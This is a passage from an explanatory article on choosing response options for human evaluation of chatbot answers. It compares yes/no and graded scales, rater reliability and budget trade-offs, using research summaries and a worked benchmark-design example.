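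### Separating people is different from agreeing about outputs

These findings conflict less with the case for binary questions than they seem to, because the surveys didn't measure whether people agree about the same thing. Preston and Colman's respondents each rated a place of their own choosing. A high retest correlation means that people who gave higher ratings than others the first time tended to do so again, which can happen even if no two people would agree about the same place.

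A rater's habitual generosity therefore raises retest reliability in the survey but lowers reliability in an evaluation of chatbot answers. Suppose that differences between the things people rate contribute 4 units of variance to their ratings, differences in generosity contribute another 4, and passing moods contribute 2. In the survey, each person rates the same restaurant with the same generosity in both sessions, so the retest reliability is (4 + 4) / 10, or 0.8. In the chatbot evaluation, only the differences between the answers count as signal, so the reliability of a single rating is 4 / 10, or 0.4. A longer scale that records differences in generosity more clearly can raise the first figure and lower the second.

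The argument about lost information does apply to AI outputs, because evaluators also want to distinguish between outputs or systems, and they can't do that with a scale that gives different outputs the same score. Khashabi and colleagues found that averages on five categories were slightly steadier than yes/no scores, which fits this argument, although they tested only one system.

Long questionnaires can make up for coarse answers. In Yang and colleagues' simulations with 200 respondents, moving from a three-point to a continuous scale raised reliability from 0.81 to 0.86 with 11 questions, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 with 61. A rubric with dozens of yes/no criteria may therefore be only slightly less reliable than one with graded answers, provided that the criteria all bear on the same quality. A benchmark that asks one yes/no question about each output can't make up for coarse answers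 in this way.

Even when people rate the same items twice, the verdict on a scale depends on the statistic. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, asked 87 patients awaiting knee replacements how much 19 possible goals of the operation mattered to them. The patients used three scales, and answered again within two weeks:

| Scale | Same answer both times | Quadratically weighted kappa | Goals that at least 75% of patients put in the top category |
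|---|---|---|---|
| Three points | 88.5% | 0.63 | 14 |
| Five points | 75.3% | 0.47 | 6 |
| Nine points | 67.8% | 0.78 | 15 |

The nine-point scale had the lowest raw agreement and the highest kappa. The five-point scale's low kappa may be due more to its labels than its length. Its last two options were "I do not expect this" and "this does not apply to me", which aren't clearly different amounts of importance. The last column uses data from the first survey and counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as the top category of the nine-point scale. The number of goals patients appeared to agree on more than doubled between one page of the questionnaire and the next, though their priorities presumably didn't change.

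### When nearly every answer passes

Suppose two chatbots explain why the sky is blue, and neither makes a mistake. One explanation is clear enough for a child to follow, while the other is muddled and only just adequate. If raters are asked whether each answer is correct, both pass. The raters can agree perfectly, and a second panel can replicate all their judgements, but those judgements still won't show which chatbot explains things better.

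The problem grows as systems improve. Suppose that the quality of each system's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that system A is on average half a standard deviation better than system B. The table shows how many answers from each system an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, if raters all used the same cut point:

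| Average quality relative to the cut point (A, B) | Pass rates (A, B) | Answers needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| +0.25, −0.25 | 60%, 40% | 97 |
| +1.5, +1.0 | 93%, 84% | 182 |
| +2.5, +2.0 | 99.4%, 97.7% | 815 |

If raters could report quality exactly, 63 answers per system would be enough in every row. A yes/no question therefore needs only about 1.5 times as many answers when the cut point lies between the two systems, but 13 times as many when almost everything passes. The evaluator could avoid the larger increase by asking a stricter question, but she would have to know in advance roughly how good the systems are.

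Graded scales also have a top rating, and raters may give it to most answers. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers used a four-level scale to rate how completely an answer covered the relevant information in a news article. The workers chose the top rating, "complete", in 81% of their judgements of GPT-4's answers and 70% of those of human experts' answers. A scale with three labels for incomplete answers and only one for complete answers does little to show that one good system is better than another.

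Pass/fail verdicts also hide how far an output is from the cutoff. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. Say the cutoff is 60 and three outputs have scores of 50, 62 and 70. If a change in the system increases every score's distance from the cutoff by half, the scores become 45, 63 and 75. The bad output is now worse and the good ones are better, but the verdicts are the same. Adding a third grade for scores above 72 would reveal the improvement in the best output. Cole constructed 14 such changes from a language model's grades of answers to maths and science questions. All 14 were invisible with pass/fail verdicts and visible with three grades. The grades did not come from people, and Cole's statistical model did not fit a third dataset, on health, but pass/fail verdicts hide the distance from the cutoff whoever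 gives them.

Coarse scoring can change a leaderboard as well. In *Grading the Unannotated*, Veys, Gasco and Decorte (2026) describe a contest in which systems had to search a European catalogue of 13,939 skills for those that matched a sentence from a job advertisement. Earlier benchmarks accepted only the few skills that human annotators had picked and treated all others as equally wrong. The contest graded candidate skills from 0 to 4. Among the top twelve teams, the graded ranking had a Kendall's tau of only 0.06 with the ranking by binary scores, so the two rankings put about 35 of the 66 pairs of teams in the same order, compared with 33 expected by chance.

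This is weaker evidence against binary judgement than it looks. Much of the information in the new scores came from judging thousands of previously unlabelled skills, and yes/no labels for those skills might also have reordered the teams. The top teams' scores may also have been too close for any two measures to rank them alike. The grades themselves came from yes/no questions. A language model answered up to four in a fixed order, starting with whether the skill belonged to the same occupational field, and the first "no" determined the grade. On 280 test cases, with the top two grades merged, this method matched a human expert's grade 59% of the time. When the same model had to give the grade directly, it matched the expert 46% or 53% of the time, depending on whether it also had to give a reason. Designers can therefore get graded results from simple questions if the questions form a natural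 sequence.

### How a panel can repeat what its members can't

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for graded answers. Participants read about a situation, such as a drought in the region, and a possible effect, such as the crops dying. They rated how likely the effect was on a slider from 0 to 100. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of the 210 items. Thirty new people then rated 30 of the items, and another 30 people rated the same items with slightly different wording. The new average ratings had rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.97 with the originals.

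Individual ratings varied much more. People agreed fairly closely about effects that were very likely or very unlikely, but they did not closely agree that any item was of medium likelihood. They tended to take longer over the items they disagreed about (a correlation of 0.31), which suggests the disagreement came at least partly from the difficulty of the items and not from carelessness.

Averaging explains how both things can be true. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability:

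kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) allows a check on this formula. It uses ratings by 80 trained people of 140 recordings of language learners. Two individual raters' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.39, and a single rating of fluency had a reliability of 0.371. The formula then gives:

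| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 0.98 |

The reported reliability of the 80-person averages was between 0.976 and 0.980 across ten criteria, as the formula predicts. Each rater's quirks raise some scores and lower others, and with enough raters these effects mostly cancel out.

By the same formula, correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 between panels of about 30 imply that a single rating in Kamath and colleagues' study had a reliability of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. That is good for a single rating on a 101-point slider, but the conditions were favourable. Participants received feedback on five practice examples and had a guide to the scale, in which 66 to 84, for instance, meant "likely". The researchers also excluded everyone who failed more than one attention check. The items ranged from almost impossible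 to almost certain, so their order was easier to reproduce than it would be for outputs from several good chatbots, which would be closer together.

The study also had no yes/no version to compare with. The share of people answering yes is an average too, and it would probably have replicated well for many items, but it can separate items only where people disagree. Suppose people's impressions of three effects average 70, 80 and 90 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and everyone calls an effect likely if it scores above 50. Then 97.7%, 99.9% and almost exactly 100% of people would say yes. A panel of 30 would usually be unanimous, or one vote short of it, on all three effects, but its average slider ratings would easily rank them.

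A yes/no question could also have hidden the main difference between people and models. The eight language models in the study rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. If people rate an effect at 60 on average and a model rates it at 90, both would answer yes to "Is this likely?", so the model's overconfidence would not show.

An average can also hide disagreement. A mean of 50 might come from 30 people who all think an effect has an even chance, or from 15 who think it certain and 15 who think it impossible, and new panels could reproduce that mean in either case. Readers cannot distinguish the two cases if an evaluator publishes only averages. Kamath and colleagues tested for such splits and found no item whose ratings clearly fell into two groups, although earlier research on similar inferences had found some.

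### The implied meaning of "or"

Adding options can change people's apparent opinions, not just record them in more detail. In Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019), in *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, 200 people judged the guesses of a blindfolded character called Bob about pictures on cards. In the key case, Bob guessed "There is a cat or a dog" and the card showed both. The guess is literally true, but "or" often implies "not both". Four groups of 43 to 54 people judged the guesses with different options:

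| Options | Wrong | Kinda wrong | Neither | Kinda right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 38% | – | – | – | 62% |
| Three | 23% | – | 11% | – | 66% |
| Four | 6% | 12% | – | 43% | 39% |
| Five | 6% | 4% | 1% | 52% | 37% |

People seem to hold opposite views of the sentence when they have two options, but 89% choose "right" or "kinda right" when they have five. If those who chose the two extreme answers would have done so in any version, then the other 57% would have split almost evenly in the two-option version, with 32 percentage points going to "wrong" and 25 to "right", so people with much the same opinion would have appeared to disagree.

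Raw agreement would not show this. Two people picked at random from these groups would give the same answer 53% of the time with two options and 41% with five. But with five options, their answers would be at most one step apart 81% of the time.

The wording of the options seems to have mattered more than their number. Adding "neither" barely changed the share of people who said "right". That share fell only when "kinda right" was available. Jasbi and colleagues propose that people judge how likely a sensible speaker would be to say the sentence about that card, then compare that likelihood with a threshold for each answer. If so, the threshold for "right" must rise when a milder form of approval is available.

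The result also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Linguists often treat a rejection as a sign that the person took "or" to mean "not both". With five options, the share of people who gave a rejection is 6% if only "wrong" counts as one, and 63% if every answer short of "right" counts. The two-option figure of 38% is no more authoritative than either.

These differences matter when researchers use such judgements as the human standard for a language model. A model that calls Bob's guess wrong matches a large minority of people in the two-option version, but only 6% in the five-option version. If a benchmark scores models against the most common human answer, the correct answer is "right" in one version and "kinda right" in the other. If people had five options and the model has two, researchers have to decide whether "kinda right" counts as right or wrong, which can determine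 whether the model seems human-like. Two options are better suited to finding out whether people would accept the sentence, and five to finding out whether they notice anything odd about it.

More options don't always reveal a hidden consensus. Zhang, Ricciardi and Davidson's *How many response options in a TVJT?* compares two and five options for five kinds of sentence in a truth value judgement task, which asks whether a sentence fits a situation. In one story, Julie expects a certain poem to win a competition and thinks Nicole wrote it, but Elizabeth did. With both two and five options, people split over whether "Julie believes that Elizabeth's poem is going to win" is true. The disagreement was real, and the yes/no question represented it fairly.

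Extra options can also invite answers the researcher doesn't want. When Bob guessed "There is a cat and a dog" and the card showed only one of the animals, almost everyone with two options called him wrong. With four options, only 46% did, while 32% chose "kinda wrong" and 19% "kinda right". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate options led people to split the sentence into a true half and a false half. A rater might do the same with the chatbot that explained the sky correctly and then added a false claim about the oceans. That would suit an evaluator who wants to know how good the answer is overall, but not one who wants to know whether it contains an error. Zhang and colleagues advise varying the number of options and comparing the results.

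Yes/no answers can also depend on how forgiving people feel. Sikos, Kim and Grodner (2019), in *Social Context Modulates Tolerance for Pragmatic Violations*, asked adults to imagine tutoring an eight-year-old called Bobby, who had written true but odd sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals". Some read that Bobby was adorable and had a developmental disorder, some that he was violent and obnoxious, and others that he was still learning English. The description affected how often people accepted the sentences when they had two response options, but had no detectable effect when they had three. The middle option apparently let people mark a sentence as odd without deciding whether to excuse it. Raters might similarly be more willing to pass a borderline answer from a pleasant chatbot, although this experiment did not test that.

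### Can written explanations restore the lost detail?

Wadhwa and colleagues tried to recover finer judgements from coarse ones. Their eight crowd workers explained each rating and listed any sentences from the article that the answer should have covered. Five workers judged each answer, and they sometimes chose different labels while pointing to the same omission, or the same label for different reasons. The researchers gave GPT-4 each label and explanation, along with a scoring rubric, and had it produce a score from 0 to 100. For example, the rubric deducted 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major part of the answer.

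The average rank correlation between pairs of workers barely changed, from 0.33 with the original labels to 0.32 with the new scores. Agreement had little room to change, because the method kept the two extreme labels, "complete" and "missing all", as they were, and these made up 85% of the ratings. Merging the labels into "complete" and "not complete" would not have fixed the low agreement, since the kappa for those two categories was also only 0.33.

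To check the scores, three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the workers' ratings and explanations. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points on average. Replacing the four labels with 100, 70, 30 and 0 gave an average error of 10.1. Most of this two-point improvement came from better spacing between the labels. When the researchers gave each rating GPT-4's average score for its label, regardless of its explanation, the error was still only 8.4.

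The explanations helped to rank answers within the "missing minor" category, where GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the experts'. Within "missing major", the correlation was 0.20 and not statistically significant. The experts also agreed little with each other in that category, with correlations between pairs of them ranging from 0.16 to 0.25, so even with a shared rubric they could not reliably turn those explanations into finer grades.

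## How should a benchmark choose its response options?

The best response format depends on the result an evaluator needs, and a small pilot can show whether a format produces it. Suppose Carla is building a benchmark for a science museum. Every year, the latest chatbots will answer 600 questions about common misconceptions, such as why the sky is blue, and people will judge the answers. Three chatbots, A, B and C, take part in the first year.

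### Choosing the result and writing the question

Carla first has to decide what to publish. The museum would need a label for each answer if it wanted to display only the correct ones. It would need a score for each chatbot to see whether next year's chatbots are better than this year's. A ranking would be enough if it only wanted to pick a chatbot for its website.

A stricter panel next year could lower every score without changing the order of the things rated. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, therefore gives separate reliability coefficients for rankings and absolute scores. Each coefficient is the true variance between the things rated divided by that variance plus error, but only the one for absolute scores counts differences in overall strictness as error. For example, if the true variance is 4, the error that changes the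 order is 1, and differences in strictness add 3, reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 for rankings and 4/(4 + 1 + 3) = 0.5 for absolute scores.

Carla wants to compare years, so she needs scores. She also needs a question that leaves raters little to decide for themselves. She chooses "Is every scientific claim in this answer correct?", with the options "yes", "no" and "I can't verify this". If she asked only "Is this answer correct?", raters like Ana and Ben would disagree about whether one false aside makes an answer incorrect. As an alternative, she writes a four-point rating with a description of each level, from "mostly wrong" to "no errors".

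### Piloting two formats with new raters

Carla picks 50 questions, collects the three chatbots' answers and recruits 40 people. She divides the people at random into four panels of ten. Two panels use the yes/no question and two use the rating. Each panel judges each of the 150 answers once, so the pilot takes 600 judgements, a third of the number needed to judge all 1,800 answers once.

The same person should judge every system's answer to a given question. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* supports this rule with simulations based on nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators gave to machine translations. It measures how often all the significant differences between systems in one evaluation keep the same direction when the evaluation is repeated. For English–German translation, this happened about twice as often when the same rater judged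 every system's version of a document as when translations were not grouped this way.

These are the results of Carla's pilot, with "I can't verify this" counted as not a yes:

| Chatbot | Yes answers, first / second panel | Mean rating, first / second panel |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% / 58% | 3.5 / 3.1 |
| B | 54% / 56% | 3.2 / 2.8 |
| C | 38% / 40% | 2.7 / 2.3 |

Both formats put the chatbots in the same order twice. To choose between them, she compares the two panels on each kind of result:

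| Result needed | Comparison | Yes/no | Four-point rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label per answer | Answers that both panels or neither called fully correct | 116 of 150 (77%) | 108 of 150 (72%) |
| Score per chatbot | Average change in score, as a share of the gap between A and C | 13% | 50% |
| Ranking | A's lead over B in standard errors, first / second panel | 1.1 / 0.3 | 2.4 / 2.4 |

The yes/no question looks better for scores, and the rating looks better for rankings. The second rating panel was stricter than the first, but equally strict with all three chatbots, so the gaps between their scores did not change. Carla expresses the change in scores as a share of the gap between chatbots because percentages and ratings have different ranges.

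The pilot is too small to settle much. The five-point difference in the first row is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that either format gives better labels. The fall in the ratings may come from one unusually strict panel rather than from the format. If Carla can afford it, she should run several more panels. If she can't, the yes/no question is a reasonable choice for her purpose, but she shouldn't claim to have shown that it is better.

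There is no established size for such a pilot. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items for a related test, which checks whether a language model can replace a human annotator. Models that passed with 300 items usually also passed with about 100. In six cases, a model failed with three human annotations per item but passed with ten, so borderline results can depend on the number of annotations.

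A pilot should also check that the judgements distinguish the systems. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) analyses ratings of summaries by 16 systems, each of which summarised the same 100 articles. Differences between systems accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, but only about 1% of the variance in crowd workers' ratings, which is no more than chance would produce. The crowd workers' ratings did vary with the article, so they weren't random, but they reflected something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common and were therefore useless for ranking the systems.

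Finally, Carla looks at the escape option, "I can't verify this". The yes/no panels chose it in 18 of their 300 judgements, and ten of those concerned two questions on which scientists still disagree, so she replaces both questions. In the main collection, a physicist will judge any answer that a rater can't verify, and if the physicist can't verify it either, the answer will count as not fully correct. Carla writes this rule down before she sees any of the main results, because different ways of counting "unsure" can move a score by more than ten points. She also settles the wording, the options and the grounds for excluding a careless rater.

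### More answers or more raters?

Suppose Carla can collect 600 judgements per chatbot. She could have three people judge each of 200 answers, or one person judge each of 600. As in the GENIE experiment, the variance of the average score is the item variance (from real differences between answers) divided by the number of answers, plus the rater variance divided by the number of judgements. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for language models that answer each question several times.

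Chatbot B passes about half the time, so its yes/no judgements have a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Say that 0.15 of this is item variance and 0.10 is rater variance:

| Design | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 answers, 3 raters each | 0.15/200 + 0.10/600 | 0.030 |
| 600 answers, 1 rater each | 0.15/600 + 0.10/600 | 0.020 |

Judging more answers reduces the margin of error from about six percentage points to four. With three raters per answer, Carla would need 1,320 judgements to get the same precision. Khashabi and colleagues also got steadier scores with one label per answer. In the translation study, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

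Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for finding the better of two systems that sort items into two categories, when human labels serve as the answer key. With a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the right system. A majority vote of three raters makes the key more accurate, but it increases the better system's average lead by a factor of at most 1.5. Using three times as many items with one label each helps more, because it shrinks the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. There are exceptions, such as when new items are expensive to find or when raters' mistakes systematically favour the worse system.

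Extra raters help if Carla can't get more answers. With 200 questions, moving from one rater to three lowers the standard error from 0.035 to 0.030. Even an unlimited number of raters would lower it only to 0.027, because the 200 questions are themselves a sample. Miller recommends adding repeats only until their share of the variance is much smaller than the items' share.

The formula assumes that every judgement comes from a different person. If six people each judge 100 answers, one strict rater affects a sixth of the score, and more answers from the same six people won't fix that. Formulas from educational testing, such as the one in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), have a separate rater term that shrinks only when the number of raters grows. Suppose that raters' personal rates of saying yes have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. This accounts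 for 0.01 of the 0.10 rater variance, and Carla should divide that part by the total number of raters instead of the number of judgements:

| Raters in total | Standard error, 200 answers × 3 | Standard error, 600 answers × 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| 60 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| 600 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

Using 60 raters instead of six improves the score more than tripling the number of answers does, without requiring more judgements. This may be one reason evaluations with more raters tended to reproduce better in other laboratories. Carla therefore recruits 60 people, and each judges all three chatbots' answers to ten questions.

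Strictness matters less for rankings if the same people judge every system. It also helps to compare chatbots question by question, since a hard question tends to lower all their scores. If two chatbots' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference between them. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.)

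### When the disagreement is what you want to measure

One rater per answer is enough to estimate an average but not to measure how much people disagree about a particular answer. Suppose 60% of judgements are yes. People might split 60 to 40 on every answer, or they might all agree, accepting 60% of the answers and rejecting the rest. With one rater per answer, these cases look the same. With ten, the first would usually produce between four and eight yes votes on each answer, and the second would produce either ten or none.

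This difference explains most of the conflict between the advice above and a Google study that favours more raters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated evaluations with different numbers of items and raters. They fitted statistical models to five sets of human labels, for tasks such as judging whether comments were toxic or chatbot conversations were safe, then used the models to generate answers from simulated people and two simulated machines. Machine A's answers followed the same distribution as the people's, while machine B's had random errors added. Since A was better by design, a good evaluation should find a significant difference between them.

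The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and looked for the smallest that produced a significant difference. The table lists that budget and the number of raters per item that gave the lowest p-value, for two ways of scoring the machines. Accuracy measures whether a machine matches the most common human answer. Total variation measures how far the machine's distribution of answers is from the human distribution.

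| Labels simulated | Response options | Accuracy: budget, raters per item | Total variation: budget, raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2 | 2,500, 1 | 1,000, 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 3 | 1,000, 1 | 500, 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries (D3code) | 2 | 2,500, 2 | 1,000, 140 |
| Job-related tweets, question 1 | 5 | 250, 1 | 250, 40 |
| Job-related tweets, question 3 | 12 | 500, 100 | 250, 240 |

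For accuracy, one or two raters per item were best in four of the five cases, but for total variation the best number was always at least 40. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) advise collecting more items to measure the majority view and more raters per item to capture the range of opinion. They say evaluators often need more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough.

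That budget is less reassuring given how few items it can cover. In the last row, 250 labels with 240 raters per item are enough for only one tweet. One tweet may be enough to detect random errors in a simulated machine, but a real chatbot may be good at physics and bad at biology, and Carla could not learn that from one question. The best number of raters also depends on the goal. For the narrowest confidence interval on total variation, it was between one and eight in all five cases, not 40 or more. *Forest vs Tree* also says that nobody has yet tested its recommendations by collecting new data.

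The simulations do contain some support for short lists of options. When one answer was more common than the rest, 1,000 labels were enough to compare the machines on accuracy with anything from two to 12 options. But the best number of raters per item rose with the number of options:

| Response options | Best number of raters per item (accuracy) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 |
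| 12 | 80 |

This is likely because it takes more votes to identify the most common answer when there are many options. An evaluator who will use majority votes therefore has good reason to avoid long lists. The problem matters less for graded questions, because she can average the answers.

Even with graded ratings, the best design depends on the statistic used to compare machines. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) also simulated two machines in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* Adding raters per item helped most when they measured how far each machine's average rating was from people's, while adding items helped most when they only counted how often one machine was closer than the other. Small errors in an average matter less for that count because they often don't change which machine is closer.

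### Raters who judge many items

These simulations treat the labels for different items as independent, but in practice the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters by resampling real ratings. They used DICES, in which every rater judged every conversation, and the toxicity data, in which all 20 comments in a batch were judged by the same small group.

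For each dataset, they compared two methods. The simpler one draws ratings separately for each item and ignores who gave them. The other draws whole raters, either for the entire dataset or for a batch, so that a strict person's ratings stay together. The table shows the smallest budget that distinguished machine A from machine B, with the best number of raters per item in brackets:

| Data and statistic | Ignoring who the raters were | Keeping each rater's answers together |
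|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity, average error in the share choosing each label | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| DICES, average error in the share choosing each label | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |

Ignoring which rater gave each label made the results look more certain than they were. When the researchers kept each rater's answers together, the budget for DICES accuracy stayed at 5,000 labels, but the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. When machine B had fewer added errors, 25,000 labels seemed enough under the simpler method, but 50,000 were not enough once each rater's answers were kept together. As in Carla's benchmark with six raters, this happens because 20 labels from one person contain less information than 20 labels from 20 people.

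Pandita, Welty and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers consider more raters per item. Their results support this for measuring the distribution of opinion. For accuracy on the toxicity data, however, one rater per item was best. Results with many raters per item are less certain for that dataset, because only five people rated each comment and the simulation had to reuse their ratings.

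The exact budgets in both studies deserve little weight. For accuracy on the toxicity data, *Forest vs Tree* gives a budget of 2,500 labels, while the newer study's simpler method gives 500. For DICES, the budgets are 1,000 and 5,000 respectively, so neither simulator consistently requires more labels. Evaluators would do better to estimate the variances from their own pilot study.

### Formats for four purposes

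For checkable facts, narrow yes/no questions are a sensible default. The main evidence comes from the Google health study described by Metwally and McDuff and from the image study. Neither tested narrow graded questions, so the preference for yes/no questions over graded ones rests on judgement. The advice to include "I can't verify this" when raters may lack the knowledge, and to leave it out when the answer is visible in the text, also rests on judgement. Raters also need time, sources and, as with the scientific definitions, some knowledge of the subject.

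The evidence for using pairwise comparisons to measure overall preference is mixed. They reproduced very well for paraphrases but did poorly in the image study and the study of chatbot conversations. They suit an evaluator who wants to rank a few systems once and can collect many judgements. The number of pairs grows quickly, from three with three chatbots to 45 with ten. A win rate also depends on the opponents, so a benchmark that will add systems later is better off with graded ratings. Khashabi and colleagues chose absolute scores for their leaderboards for this reason. Offering a tie is a judgement call, but it makes sense if some outputs are equally good.

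A benchmark should use a graded question to measure the severity of harm, because a yes/no question about errors does not separate minor errors from dangerous ones. For example, a chatbot that tells a museum visitor that the sky gets its colour from the oceans merely misinforms her, but if it tells her that sunglasses are enough for watching an eclipse, she could damage her eyes.

People can grade severity consistently in some settings. In *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), two graduate students rated the risk of 120 skills for AI agents on four levels. They chose the same level for 95% of the skills and were never more than one level apart. The researchers selected the skills to cover different groups, and high agreement is harder to achieve when nearly all outputs are harmless. In the repeat of the study on scientific definitions, however, agreement about the severity of errors was close to chance.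 The translation study also found large differences between professionals' ratings of the same translations, and suggests that raters may disagree about whether an error is minor or major.

Three to five levels therefore seem wise, each defined by the consequences an answer could have, such as "could cause lasting injury". Carla could first ask raters whether an answer could cause any harm, and ask for a severity rating only from those who say yes. No experiment above tests this two-step design with people, so it also rests on judgement. If she wants to know how far visitors disagree about what is harmful, she needs many raters per answer.

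The best format for identifying causes of failure is usually a verdict followed by a list of specific causes. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of the field, found that graded scales were the most common way for people to label texts. It notes that such ratings often come without an explanation and don't show which part of a text is at fault. The translators avoided this problem by marking each error, choosing its category and calling it major or minor. The researchers then calculated a score from the marks, so they could use the same judgements to diagnose errors and rank systems.

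People can choose causes from a list about as consistently as they give verdicts, at least when they agree that something failed and have clear rules. The list should include instructions for when several causes apply, and offer "the question is faulty", "another cause" and "I can't identify the cause" as separate options. Keeping these options separate is a precaution based on judgement.

### What to publish

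Missing details kept the ReproHum team from repeating many published evaluations, so Carla should publish hers with the first results:

- **The question as raters saw it.** This includes the exact wording and order of the options, the instructions, any practice examples, and what raters could look up.
- **How often raters chose each option.** She should give escape answers separately for each chatbot, state how she counted them, and show what the scores would be under the other rules.
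- **Every raw answer.** Each needs an anonymous rater number that stays the same across items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues found few datasets they could use because public benchmarks often omit these numbers.
- **The size and precision of the study.** Miller recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error beside each score. The number of raters matters just as much when each judges many answers.
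- **Several measures of agreement.** Raw agreement, a chance-corrected coefficient and, for graded questions, a weighted coefficient with its weights named would let readers compare her results with other studies. If each answer in the main collection has only one rater, she can calculate these from answers that a second group also judged.
- **Results from a second group of raters.** She should report both groups' scores and rankings for the same answers.

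The second group doesn't need to judge every answer. Carla could have 60 new people judge a random 150 of each chatbot's answers. With the variances above, the difference between the two groups' scores for a chatbot would have a standard error of about four percentage points. A difference of more than about eight points would suggest that the two groups applied the question differently, and she would need to find out why before comparing one year's chatbots with the next.
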